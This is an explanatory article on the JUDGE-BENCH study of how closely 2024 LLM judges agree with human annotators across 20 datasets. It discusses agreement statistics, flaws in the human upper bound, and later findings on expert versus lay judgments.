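# JUDGE-BENCH: how well language models' judgments match human judgments across 20 evaluation tasks

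## What the study compared and how it measured agreement

JUDGE-BENCH is a collection of 20 datasets in which people have judged text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, how fluent a summary is, or whether a chatbot's reply is safe. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues gave the same texts to 11 large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and measured how closely the models' judgments matched the human ones. Agreement was high on some tasks and absent on others. The team released a first version in June 2024 and published the final one in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

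An LLM judge is a large language model that follows instructions to rate or label a text, and its answer replaces a human annotation (one person's label or score for one item). Researchers use LLM judges mostly because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect at scale, as Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench*. They now also use them to rank models, to supply the reward signal in training and to pick the best of several answers. (Despite the similar name, JudgeBench is a different benchmark from JUDGE-BENCH. It has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, with one objectively correct answer in each pair.) *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) traces the practice to the wish to replace human annotation, so it treats agreement with humans as the first thing to check.

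By 2024 the evidence on that point was mixed. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported in 2023 that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers at annotating text, and several other groups found that LLM judgments correlated well with human ratings. Others found substantial biases, and some papers relied on LLM judges without comparing them with people. Bavaresco and colleagues attributed the conflicting results to narrow tests. Most earlier studies covered a few datasets and a few models, often only closed commercial ones, and a good result on news summaries is weak evidence about medical advice. A company may also retrain or retire a closed model at any time, after which nobody can repeat the evaluation.

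### The datasets

The collection holds 71,530 items. The texts are in English, except in the translation datasets, which pair English with German or Chinese.

| Task | Datasets | Items | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | CoLA, CoLA-grammar, Switchboard, Dailydialog | 2,286 | Whether a sentence is grammatical; which constructions it contains; whether a reply plausibly belongs to a dialogue |
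| Reasoning | ROSCOE, Inferential strategies | 1,056 | Quality or logical soundness of a model's written reasoning |
| Planning | Recipe-generation | 52 | Six properties of machine-written recipes, such as structure and verbosity |
| Toxicity and safety | Medical-safety, DICES, ToxicChat | 10,695 | Seriousness of medical questions and risk in the answers; safety of chatbot replies; toxicity of users' prompts |
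| Dialogue | Topical Chat, Persona Chat | 120 | Whether a reply is natural, interesting, and so on |
| Translation | WMT 2020 and WMT 2023, each English-German and Chinese-English | 53,929 | Quality of the translation |
| Summarisation | SummEval, QAGS, NewsRoom | 2,973 | Coherence, fluency, relevance, factual consistency |
| Instruction following | LLMBar | 419 | Which of two answers follows the instruction |

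Some datasets ask for a graded judgment, which is a score on an ordered scale. In one item from Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations, a speaker breaks off while talking about playing ball through four years of college, and the other replies, "I also like The Cosby Show". The task is to rate how plausible it is that this reply belongs to the dialogue, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Other datasets ask for a categorical judgment, which is a choice among labels. DICES, for example, offers safe, unsafe and unsure.

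Translations make up three quarters of the items, but they do not dominate the overall averages, which give equal weight to each of the 32 rows in which the study reports its scores. A row of 52 recipes therefore counts as much as a row of 19,974 Chinese-English translations. There are 17 categorical rows and 15 graded ones, because the study splits some datasets into parts and three datasets contain both kinds of judgment. Some of the material may have been in the models' training data. The study's overview marks four datasets (CoLA, CoLA-grammar, SummEval and NewsRoom) as possibly leaked, two as not leaked, and the rest as undetermined.

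### How the models gave their judgments

The team chose 11 models that did well on public leaderboards in 2024, so the scores apply to LLM judges from that year. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-1.5 are proprietary. Anyone can download the other nine, which are Llama-3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Mixtral-8x22B, Command R, Command R+, OLMo and Starling-7B.

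Where possible, the models received the same instructions as the human annotators. The overview lists such guidelines for ten of the 20 datasets. For the other ten, which include all the translation data, the team wrote prompts based on the descriptions in the original papers. In every prompt, the team also instructed the model to answer with one of the permitted values and no explanation. The proprietary models could produce at most five tokens (words or fragments of words), and the others at most 25. Randomness was switched off, so the models always chose the most likely next token.

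This setup is minimal, and the study also tested alternatives. It used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before answering, with nine of the models and raised the token limit to 1,000. On three difficult datasets, it also tried worked examples and reworded prompts. None of these changes consistently improved the results.

Some answers contained no permitted label or score. A model might refuse, offer general medical help or copy part of the prompt. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each invalid answer with a random draw from the permitted labels or scores, so every model had the same number of judgments on a given dataset. This keeps a model from gaining by skipping hard items, but it also means that the results don't distinguish declining to judge from judging badly.

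### Kappa and Spearman's correlation

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which the model and the human give the same answer. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a model each sort 100 comments, and each labels 90 harmless and 10 toxic. They give the same label to 86 comments, 83 harmless and 3 toxic. Their agreement is high, at 86%, but the model found only 3 of the 10 comments that the person considered toxic.

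Cohen's kappa, the study's measure for categorical judgments, corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if they kept their habits but ignored the comments:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here both would say "harmless" by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of comments and "toxic" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If the judges had each called half the comments toxic, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. Kappas from datasets with very different mixes of labels are therefore hard to compare.

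The formula can also be used to calculate how much kappa falls when random labels replace invalid answers. Suppose two labels are equally common and a model's valid answers match the human ones 80% of the time, for a kappa of 0.60. If only 35% of its answers are valid and the rest are replaced at random, expected agreement drops to about 60% and kappa to 0.21. GPT-4o's valid response rate on Medical-safety was 35%, so nearly two thirds of the answers behind its near-zero score there were random. Random replacement cannot fully explain the low scores on that dataset, because Mistral-7B gave only valid answers and did no better. The study's main comparison includes only the six models whose valid response rates averaged about 98% or more across all the datasets. GPT-4o is one of them because a single low rate barely changes its average.

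For graded judgments the study uses Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the items and ignores the scores themselves. Say that human annotators give five translations 20, 45, 60, 75 and 90 points, and a model gives the same five 50, 40, 70, 95 and 85. The human ranks, from worst to best, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model's are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four translations are one rank out of place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the standard formula for five items without ties gives

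1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.80

Adding five points to each of the model's scores does not change their ranks, so the correlation stays at 0.80. A second model that scored every translation exactly ten points higher than the humans did would have a perfect correlation of 1. Spearman's correlation therefore does not reveal whether a judge is uniformly too lenient. Such leniency does not affect how translations are ranked, but it can lead to publishing some that are not good enough.

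Ties are a smaller problem. Many items share a score on a scale from 1 to 5. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, a paper on comparing brain activity with computational models, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) found that a crude model that predicts many ties can get a higher Spearman correlation than the true model.

### The human upper bound

A correlation of 0.5 with human judgments is poor if people agree almost perfectly with each other, but may be excellent if they hardly agree. The first version of the study measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, but it works for any number of annotators and with missing annotations. The values range from 0.08 for Topical Chat to 1.0 for Inferential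 strategies.

The final version moved the alphas to an appendix and added a human upper bound beside the models' scores in the 14 rows where individual annotations allowed one. To compute it, the team simulated a single annotator by picking one of the available annotations at random for each item. They measured this annotator's agreement with the pooled human judgment by kappa or Spearman's correlation, repeated the procedure 1,000 times and averaged the results. They reasoned that a model cannot match the pooled judgment better than a single person does. Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that, with a few exceptions, the models scored well below this bound.

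Each annotator's own label counts toward the pooled label, which inflates their agreement with it. If three people labelled comments safe or unsafe by tossing coins, without reading them, and the majority became the pooled label, each person would still agree with it on 75% of the comments, for a kappa of 0.5. Each would differ from the majority only when the other two both got the opposite result, which happens a quarter of the time.

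The size of the effect for graded judgments can be calculated, although the study does not do so. If three annotators' scores each have variance 1 and any two annotators' scores have correlation r, the covariance of one annotator's scores with the average of all three is (1 + 2r)/3. The 1 comes from that annotator's own score. The variance of the average is also (1 + 2r)/3, so dividing the covariance by the square root of this variance gives an expected correlation of √((1 + 2r)/3). If the scores are pure noise, r is 0 and the expected correlation is about 0.58.

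Comparing each annotator with the average of only the other two fixes this problem. The expected correlation is then r / √((1 + r)/2), which is correctly 0 for pure noise. The table shows the results of both formulas for the graded datasets with three annotators per item, using alpha in place of r.

| Dataset | Alpha | Reported upper bound | Expected, annotator inside the pool | Expected, annotator against the other two |
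|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical Chat | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| WMT 2020 Chinese-English | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| NewsRoom | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Persona Chat | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| WMT 2020 English-German | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Four of the five reported bounds lie within a few hundredths of the value that noise would give. So does the bound of 0.58 for Topical Chat's categorical judgments, although the formula does not strictly apply to it because it is a kappa. Only the bound for the English-German translations is clearly higher. A bound of about 0.6 from three annotators is therefore nearly uninformative, because the annotators may share a weak standard or none at all.

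Alpha is only a rough stand-in for r, as the poor fit for Persona Chat suggests. The study reports one alpha for each whole dataset, while the bounds average over several properties. Alpha also falls when some annotators are stricter than others, even if they all rank the items the same way. Some values in the last column are therefore probably too low.

The flaw matters less in large pools. With k annotators, pure noise gives a correlation of 1/√k, which is 0.58 for three people and 0.1 for a hundred. The flaw therefore has little effect on DICES, which has roughly 70 raters per item in one part and 120 in another. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers know the problem well. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones*, a brain-imaging paper, states that a group average that includes the individual slightly overestimates the true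 ceiling. Nili and colleagues call such an average overfitted and also compute a lower limit by leaving each subject out of the average in turn.

JUDGE-BENCH also differs from the neuroscience method in scoring a model against the annotators' pooled judgments. Nili and colleagues score a model by its average correlation with single subjects, and the group average sets a hard limit on that score because nothing can lie closer to all the subjects at once. In JUDGE-BENCH, a model that captured exactly what the annotators have in common, without any one person's quirks, could match the pool better than any individual does, so the "upper bound" is not a bound. GPT-4o exceeded it on the recipes, with 0.78 against 0.65. Bavaresco and colleagues allow for such cases but attribute them to error in the estimates.

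Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, measure a typical person's performance separately from the best performance an ideal model could reach. They compared 16 LLMs with averaged human ratings of how strongly people associate phrases such as "a defined jawline" with women, men or non-binary people. They measure a typical person's performance by correlating each rater's ratings with the average of all the others. They calculate the ideal model's limit as the square root of the averaged ratings' reliability, ICC(1,k), which estimates how much of the variation in those averages is signal.

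With three annotators that second ceiling is roughly √(3r/(1 + 2r)). At r = 0.5 it is 0.87, above the 0.82 that the JUDGE-BENCH method would give. At r = 0.11 it is 0.52, well below the method's 0.64. The two cross at r = 0.25, so the reported bounds are too generous where people agree little and too strict where they agree well. (GPT-4o's correlation on NewsRoom was 0.59, more than the 0.52 that an ideal model should manage if r were really 0.11. The NewsRoom annotators probably ordered the summaries more alike than their alpha suggests.)

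A model can fall short of human agreement on one comparison and exceed it on another. On Topical Chat's graded judgments, GPT-4o scored 0.26, less than half the reported bound of 0.56 but more than the roughly 0.11 that one annotator would be expected to reach against the other two. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports the fairer comparison for an LLM judge and four human annotators who scored the same answers about images. The judge's scores correlated at 0.698 with the average of the four people, while each person's correlated at 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three. The judge had a small advantage because an average of four people is steadier than an average of three, but at this level of agreement that adds only about 0.02, too little to explain the whole difference.

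## How agreement varied by task and property

Of these 2024 models, GPT-4o agreed most with people on average, with a kappa of 0.28 over the 17 categorical rows and a Spearman correlation of 0.50 over the 15 graded ones. Two downloadable models came close, Llama-3.1-70B at 0.28 and 0.43 and Mixtral-8x22B at 0.24 and 0.44. Command R+ was the weakest of the six main models, at 0.10 and 0.30. Bavaresco and colleagues saw the small gap between GPT-4o and the best downloadable models as good news for anyone who wants to repeat an evaluation later.

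The averages are a poor guide to any particular dataset. GPT-4o's kappas have a standard deviation of 0.32, which is more than their mean, and its correlations have a standard deviation of 0.21. The table shows some of the contrasts. A dash means the study gives no human upper bound.

| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.80 | – |
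| QAGS | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.46 | – |
| Inferential strategies | Kappa | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Medical-safety | Kappa | 0.01 | -0.03 | – |
| DICES-990 | Kappa | -0.24 | -0.17 | 0.27 |
| ROSCOE-GSM8K | Spearman | 0.82 | 0.83 | – |
| Recipe-generation | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| WMT 2020 English-German | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| SummEval | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.44 | – |
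| Topical Chat | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| WMT 2023 English-German | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.14 | – |

Some tasks are harder for people too, but that explains only part of the variation. Across the eight graded datasets that have a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among human annotators, GPT-4o's scores correlate with the alphas at about 0.53. Human agreement would then account for a little over a quarter of the variance in GPT-4o's scores, though eight datasets are too few for a precise estimate.

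Agreement varied widely even between two datasets for the same task, English-German translation. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.63 on the 2020 data and 0.22 on the 2023 data. The 2020 raters were professional translators using a scale from 0 to 6, while the 2023 raters were professional or semi-professional annotators using a slider from 0 to 100. If each 2023 score came from one person, it would be noisier than the 2020 scores, which averaged three ratings. Assuming annotators agreed roughly as well as in 2020 (an alpha of 0.50), that noise would lower a correlation of 0.63 to about 0.51, still far above 0.22. The 2023 translations may also have been closer in quality and so harder to rank, but the study does not test this.

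### Differences between models and between properties

Each pair in LLMBar has a good answer and a bad one. The bad answers are ordinary in the natural part of the dataset but were designed to fool LLM judges in the adversarial part. The six main models had kappas between 0.54 and 0.84 on the natural part. On the adversarial part, GPT-4o scored 0.58, Llama-3.1-70B 0.46, Gemini-1.5 0.29, Mixtral-8x22B 0.20, Command R+ 0.11 and Mixtral-8x7B 0.06. If the good answer comes first half the time, a kappa of 0.58 means picking it in 79% of cases, and a kappa of 0.06 means picking it in 53%, barely better than chance. The other five models scored between -0.10 and -0.20, so they picked the bad answer more often than the good one.

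The six main models all did about equally badly on the 2023 Chinese-English translations, scoring between 0.14 and 0.19, so choosing a different one as the judge would hardly have helped.

GPT-4o had the best score of the six models, alone or tied, in 18 of the 32 rows, but it was well behind in some of the others. On CoLA's grammaticality judgments it scored 0.34, while Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.55. On the summaries in SummEval it scored 0.35, while Mixtral-8x22B scored 0.54. Someone who chose a judge by overall average would have ended up with a weaker one for both tasks.

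Results can also change from one version of a model to the next. In the first version of the study, Bavaresco and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B instead of Llama-3.1-70B. From the older model to the newer one, kappa on Inferential strategies rose from 0.08 to 0.40, while correlation on Switchboard fell from 0.60 to 0.45. The averages changed little, with kappa going from 0.24 to 0.28 and correlation from 0.42 to 0.43. GPT-4o's scores were almost the same in both versions of the study, so a change in the prompts is an unlikely explanation.

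Bavaresco and colleagues also averaged the graded scores by property. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 did best on the acceptability of dialogue replies and on verbosity. The two Mixtral models did best on coherence and on consistency, meaning whether a summary's facts match the source. No model did well on engagingness, or how interesting a reply is. The team questioned the common practice of using one model, usually a GPT model, to judge many properties.

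That conclusion is reasonable, but the data do not cleanly separate the effect of a property from the effect of the dataset it was measured on. The consistency scores come only from SummEval and the verbosity scores only from the 52 recipes. The engagingness scores come from Topical Chat and Persona Chat, which have 60 items each and low agreement between annotators (as measured by alpha). With 60 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, and most of the models' correlations on these two datasets were not significant. This may be because the models are bad at recognising an engaging reply or because the annotators had different ideas of what one is.

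The categorical scores on the same dialogues are even less stable. Command R+ averaged 0.48 over two properties on Persona Chat, with a standard deviation of 0.74. Those figures imply scores of about 1.0 and -0.04, so the model agreed perfectly with people on one property and no better than chance on the other. Both Mixtral models show nearly the same split, while Gemini-1.5 scored about zero on both properties. Jumps like this are likely when almost every item has the same label. If people answered "yes" for 59 replies and "no" for one, a model that matches every label gets a kappa of 1, and a model that always answers "yes" gets 0, although the two models disagree about only one reply.

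### The failures on safety

The lowest scores were on DICES and Medical-safety. Without the four rows for these datasets, GPT-4o's average kappa would have been 0.42 instead of 0.28. The models did better on ToxicChat, another safety-related task, where they had to detect toxic prompts and attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules. The six main models scored between 0.28 and 0.49 there.

According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), the human raters answered 16 or 24 detailed questions about each chatbot conversation, covering matters such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation, and a rule turned each person's answers into an overall label. Any "yes" made the conversation unsafe, at least one "unsure" with no "yes" made it unsure, and only a "no" to every question made it safe. The LLM judges had a different task, because they got a short prompt and had to give the overall label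 directly.

The six main models gave valid answers at least 98% of the time, so refusals don't explain the low scores. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute them to the models' preference for "unsafe" and "unsure" over "safe". This can explain a kappa near zero but not a clearly negative one, because kappa already accounts for how often each judge uses each label. Suppose people label 70 of 100 conversations safe and 30 unsafe, while a model labels 10 safe and 90 unsafe. If the model picks its 10 at random, it will agree with people on about 34 conversations (7 safe and 27 unsafe). That is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is about 0. Kappa is negative only if the model is more likely to call a conversation safe when people consider it unsafe.

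Several results suggest such a reversal. GPT-4o, the best model overall, had the lowest score of the 11 models on DICES-990, at -0.24, while Command R scored -0.02. When the prompt explained safety in more detail, Llama-3.1-70B's kappa on the expert labels fell from -0.13 to -0.36. A model that was only guessing would not get worse with a more detailed explanation. The models may have reacted to something in the conversations, such as an unpleasant topic, that people thought the chatbot had handled well. An error in matching the labels could also produce this pattern. The study does not investigate either possibility.

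The questions in Medical-safety come from an online medical forum, and both people and machines wrote the answers. GPT-4o's valid response rate of 35% is an average over two judgments, the seriousness of the question and the risk in the answer. The reported standard deviation implies rates of about 61% on one and 9% on the other. The five-token limit on responses may be part of the reason, because introductory words could have used up the whole response. But Gemini-1.5 had the same limit and gave valid responses 97% of the time.

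Replacing invalid answers at random pulled such scores towards zero, but it doesn't fully explain them. Mistral-7B, which had no invalid answers, and Llama-3.1-70B, which had 4%, both scored -0.03. Replacing 4% of answers at random removes only about 4% of any agreement. Chain-of-thought prompting did not help either, and all nine models tested with it scored between -0.02 and 0.03.

Kappa may have hidden some agreement here. The question labels run from "Not medical" to "Serious", but ordinary kappa ignores this order, so a label one level off counts the same as one several levels off. A model that rated every question one level too high would order them as the human labels do but never match a label. A rank correlation would capture that agreement, but the study reports only kappa for this dataset.

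### Chain-of-thought, worked examples and rewording

The chain-of-thought prompts, which required a fixed closing sentence naming the correct label, did not help GPT-4o overall. Its average correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.48 and its average kappa from 0.28 to 0.24. Much of the fall in kappa comes from CoLA-grammar, where the team ran GPT-4o on only a tenth of the items and its score dropped from 0.47 to -0.04.

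Reasoning improved agreement most clearly on LLMBar's adversarial part, where Llama-3.1-70B went from 0.46 to 0.92, or from 73% to 96% correct with balanced answers. GPT-4o went from 0.58 to 0.67. But Mixtral-8x7B fell from 0.06 to -0.07, and Llama-3.1-8B from -0.18 to -0.30. Reasoning helped the models that could already identify some of the misleading answers, and most of the others did worse with it.

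With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's kappa on ROSCOE-GSM8K, which contains GPT-3's written solutions to mathematical word problems, fell from 0.59 to 0.29, and Mixtral-8x7B's fell from 0.58 to -0.29. Their graded scores on the same solutions hardly changed (0.82 both times for GPT-4o, and 0.79 and 0.81 for Mixtral-8x7B). Categorical scores also fell on ROSCOE-CosmosQA, which contains GPT-3's reasoning about everyday situations. Eight of the nine models had negative kappas there with chain-of-thought prompting, compared with two without it. The models could probably still assess the reasoning, since their graded scores held up. The required closing sentence may have led them to mix up the labels, although the categorical and graded questions also covered different properties.

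Some apparent gains are doubtful too. GPT-4o's kappa on Topical Chat rose from 0.05 to 0.57, but the standard deviation of 0.61 across the two properties implies a perfect kappa on one and about 0.14 on the other. As on Persona Chat, the perfect kappa could depend on very few replies.

Worked examples and reworded prompts were tested with three models on the expert part of DICES and the two WMT 2023 datasets. Four worked examples, two of good translations and two of bad ones, raised Llama-3.1-8B's agreement score from 0.08 to 0.19 on English-German and from 0.02 to 0.15 on Chinese-English. The two larger models gained at most 0.06. On DICES, six examples raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from -0.11 to -0.01 but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from -0.13 to -0.22. Shorter instructions for the translation tasks lowered the average score of the two larger models and did not reliably help the smallest. The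 worst results were therefore not easy to fix with a better prompt, but these tests give little evidence of how much the wording matters on the other 17 datasets.

### Instruction following and mathematical reasoning

Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that models can reliably judge instruction following and written mathematical reasoning. The study has no human upper bound for LLMBar or ROSCOE, so this conclusion is based only on the models' scores.

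On instruction following, the better models agreed well with human judgments of ordinary answers. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3.1-70B all had kappas of about 0.8. They were less reliable on answers meant to mislead, where GPT-4o with the standard prompt would still pick the wrong answer in about one of five pairs. Such errors matter most when a judge's verdicts are used for training, because training then rewards any answer that fools the judge. Llama-3.1-70B's score of 0.92 shows that a 2024 model could do much better when allowed to reason first, but no other model came near that score.

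The evidence on mathematics comes from one part of ROSCOE, the GSM8K solutions. All six main models ranked these much as people did, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.83. Their agreement with people on labels was less consistent. GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.59, with about 0.84 on one property and about 0.34 on the other, while Command R+ averaged 0.0. On ROSCOE-DROP, where GPT-3 had to reason about facts and numbers in a passage, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.57 and its kappa 0.29.

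Inferential strategies is a harder test of whether a model can tell sound reasoning from unsound. Human annotators labelled whether the reasoning was valid in language models' attempts at propositional logic problems. They agreed completely, so a vague standard cannot explain a low score. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.42 and Llama-3.1-70B 0.40, while Gemini-1.5 scored 0.22 and the other three main models were close to zero. If valid and invalid arguments were equally common, 0.42 would mean that GPT-4o was wrong about 29% of them. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score only to 0.47. The models' success on school mathematics did not extend to formal logic, and even on mathematics they were better at ranking solutions than at labelling them.

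## Whether annotator expertise and the source of the text explain the differences

Annotator expertise and the source of the text seem to explain part of the variation in how well the models agreed with people. The models agreed more with non-expert annotators than with experts, and more on human-written text than on machine-written text. But in both comparisons, the two groups of datasets also differ in their tasks, which could produce the same pattern.

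### Experts and non-experts

On the graded datasets, every model had a higher average correlation with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features, which LLMs also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. They call this explanation speculative.

The non-experts mostly rated how plausible a reply was in a dialogue (Switchboard and Dailydialog) and how good a news summary was (NewsRoom). The experts rated translations, written reasoning and chatbot replies. GPT-4o's correlations average 0.65 over the three non-expert rows and 0.45 over the ten expert rows. Most of this gap comes from four expert rows whose low scores may have other causes. All the models did badly on the two WMT 2023 datasets, and the annotators of Topical Chat and Persona Chat agreed little among themselves. Without these four rows, GPT-4o's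 average with experts rises to 0.60, and Llama-3.1-70B's rises from 0.37 to 0.52, close to its 0.55 with non-experts. Expertise may still have an effect, since removing the lowest scores from the lower-scoring group always narrows a gap, but much of the pattern depends on a few datasets.

DICES-350 allows a better comparison, because experts and crowd workers labelled the same 350 conversations.

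| Model | Kappa with experts | Kappa with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | -0.20 | -0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | -0.13 | -0.18 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | -0.15 | -0.08 |
| Gemini-1.5 | -0.03 | -0.02 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | -0.11 | -0.11 |
| Command R+ | 0.01 | -0.08 |

Three models agreed slightly more with the experts' labels and two with the crowd's. Each kappa has a sampling error of roughly 0.05, so most of these differences could be noise. The table shows no sign of a general advantage for non-experts, but the models agreed with both groups at about chance level or below, so their scores can't show which group is easier to match. SummEval would have been more informative, since both experts and crowd workers rated its summaries and the models did reasonably well on it, but the study reports only one score per model there.

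### Later studies in specialist fields

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of experts and lay people on the same texts. The researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answered each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their field, and so did ten lay people per field. GPT-4 agreed with the lay people 80% of the time in both fields, but only 64% of the time with the dietitians and 60% with the psychologists. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field and lowered its agreement with the lay people by four.

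The reasons given for the choices are consistent with LLMs relying on surface features. GPT-4 often treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts often preferred a short answer that would not overwhelm a client. GPT-4 also overlooked errors that the experts considered harmful. The samples were small, however. GPT-4's overall agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if each were calculated from 25 pairs. If so, its agreement with lay people and its agreement with experts differ by four pairs in dietetics and five in mental health.

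More recent judges have matched experts well even where lay people showed little agreement with one another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts, a group of lay raters and LLM judges rated replies meant to give emotional support. A Qwen model and a Claude model agreed with the average of the two experts' ratings at a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on which quality of the replies they rated. The lay raters barely agreed with one another, at 0.08 to 0.27 on a similar scale.

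How ambiguous a text is may matter more than who judges it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts, trained coders, crowd workers and LLMs labelled the same 20 texts. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the ten texts where the LLMs agreed most, but 60% of the time on the ten where the LLMs agreed least. The experts' agreement with the coders and the LLMs was also lower on the second ten. If expert datasets contain more of these ambiguous texts, LLM judges will score lower on them even if they apply the same standard as the experts.

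Studies in medicine show that the result depends heavily on the task and the judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) covers eight LLM judges and five clinical tasks. On three tasks, the best judge agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, or more often (82% against 77%, 91% against 88%, and 68% against 67%). On the other two, it agreed less often (87% against 92% and 84% against 95%). These figures somewhat overstate how well any single judge did, because the best judge was not always the same model. On the task where Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 68%, Claude-Opus-4.6 and GPT-5 reached only 28–30%.

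Agreement can also vary between criteria within one study. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of LLM judges came within one point of clinicians' scores 84% of the time on triage and 79% of the time on safety. The clinicians came that close to each other on triage 70% of the time. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three LLM judges labelled 95 simulated emergency consultations. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the AI had given in to the patient, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94, but the panel never used the label for avoiding the issue, which the physicians applied to 5% and 11% of the conversations. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with clinical experts on the correctness and relevance of long medical answers about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or better. A short review in *AI Consilium* (2026) describes less favourable results, including a comparison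 of five LLM judges in which the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

The direction of the judges' errors also varies. The panel in *PatientAgentBench* was mostly stricter than the clinicians, while all four LLM judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. The two clinicians agreed at a kappa of only 0.47 on those 50 items, so how lenient the judges appear depends partly on which clinician is the reference.

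In *PLAWBENCH*, a legal benchmark, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges scoring guides written by legal experts and compared the judges' scores with those of three experts. Gemini 3 Pro's correlations with the experts were 0.75 for case analysis, 0.69 for drafting documents and 0.86 for consultations. GPT-5.1's were slightly higher for the first two, at 0.78 and 0.71, but only 0.38 for consultations. That low correlation may be based on few cases, because the team tested the judges on only a sample of the benchmark's 60 consultation questions.

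Together, these studies do not support a general rule that LLM judges agree more with non-experts than with experts. The clearest evidence for that rule comes from one older model and 50 pairs of answers. Newer judges match specialists on some tasks and criteria but agree poorly with them on others in the same field.

### Human-written and machine-written text

All the models agreed more with people on human-written text than on machine-written text, for both graded and categorical judgments. Bavaresco and colleagues link this to earlier work by Xu and others on models' bias towards their own output, and advise caution in using LLMs to evaluate machine-written text.

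Switchboard and Dailydialog are the only graded datasets that consist entirely of human-written text. They are also two of the three graded datasets with non-expert annotators, so the patterns for text source and annotator expertise partly reflect the same data. GPT-4o's correlations of 0.66 and 0.69 on them might be high because the text is human-written, because the annotators are not experts, or because the task is different and people agree fairly well on whether a reply fits a dialogue. GPT-4o's correlations were even higher on two machine-written datasets, the recipes and the solutions to mathematical problems.

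In the categorical data, much of the gap between human-written and machine-written text comes from DICES. GPT-4o's kappa averages 0.43 on the human-written text in CoLA, CoLA-grammar and ToxicChat, and 0.20 over nine rows of machine-written text. (These averages exclude LLMBar, whose bad answers were specially constructed, and the datasets that mix both kinds of text.) Without the three DICES rows, the machine-written average rises to 0.41. Llama-3.1-70B then does better on machine-written text, at 0.44 against 0.38, although the other four main models still do better on human-written text. The errors on DICES are also evidence against a bias in favour of machines, because the models too rarely called a chatbot's replies safe.

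The judges also had not written most of the text they judged. GPT-3 produced the reasoning in ROSCOE, and the summaries in SummEval came from models trained on news articles. Inferential strategies is probably an exception. Llama-2-chat, Zephyr and a version of Mistral-7B wrote its arguments, so Mistral-7B may have judged some of its own work. Mistral-7B's kappa on this task was 0.01, but Mixtral-8x22B and Starling-7B, which wrote none of the arguments, scored at most 0.02.

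Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change a rank correlation, so even a strong preference for machine-written text may not lower it. The table shows the scores that a hypothetical judge gives five texts if it agrees exactly with people, except that it adds 15 points to every machine-written text.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | – |
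| Judge, if all five are machine-written | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 1.00 |
| Judge, if only A and C are machine-written | 45 | 40 | 65 | 60 | 70 | 0.80 |

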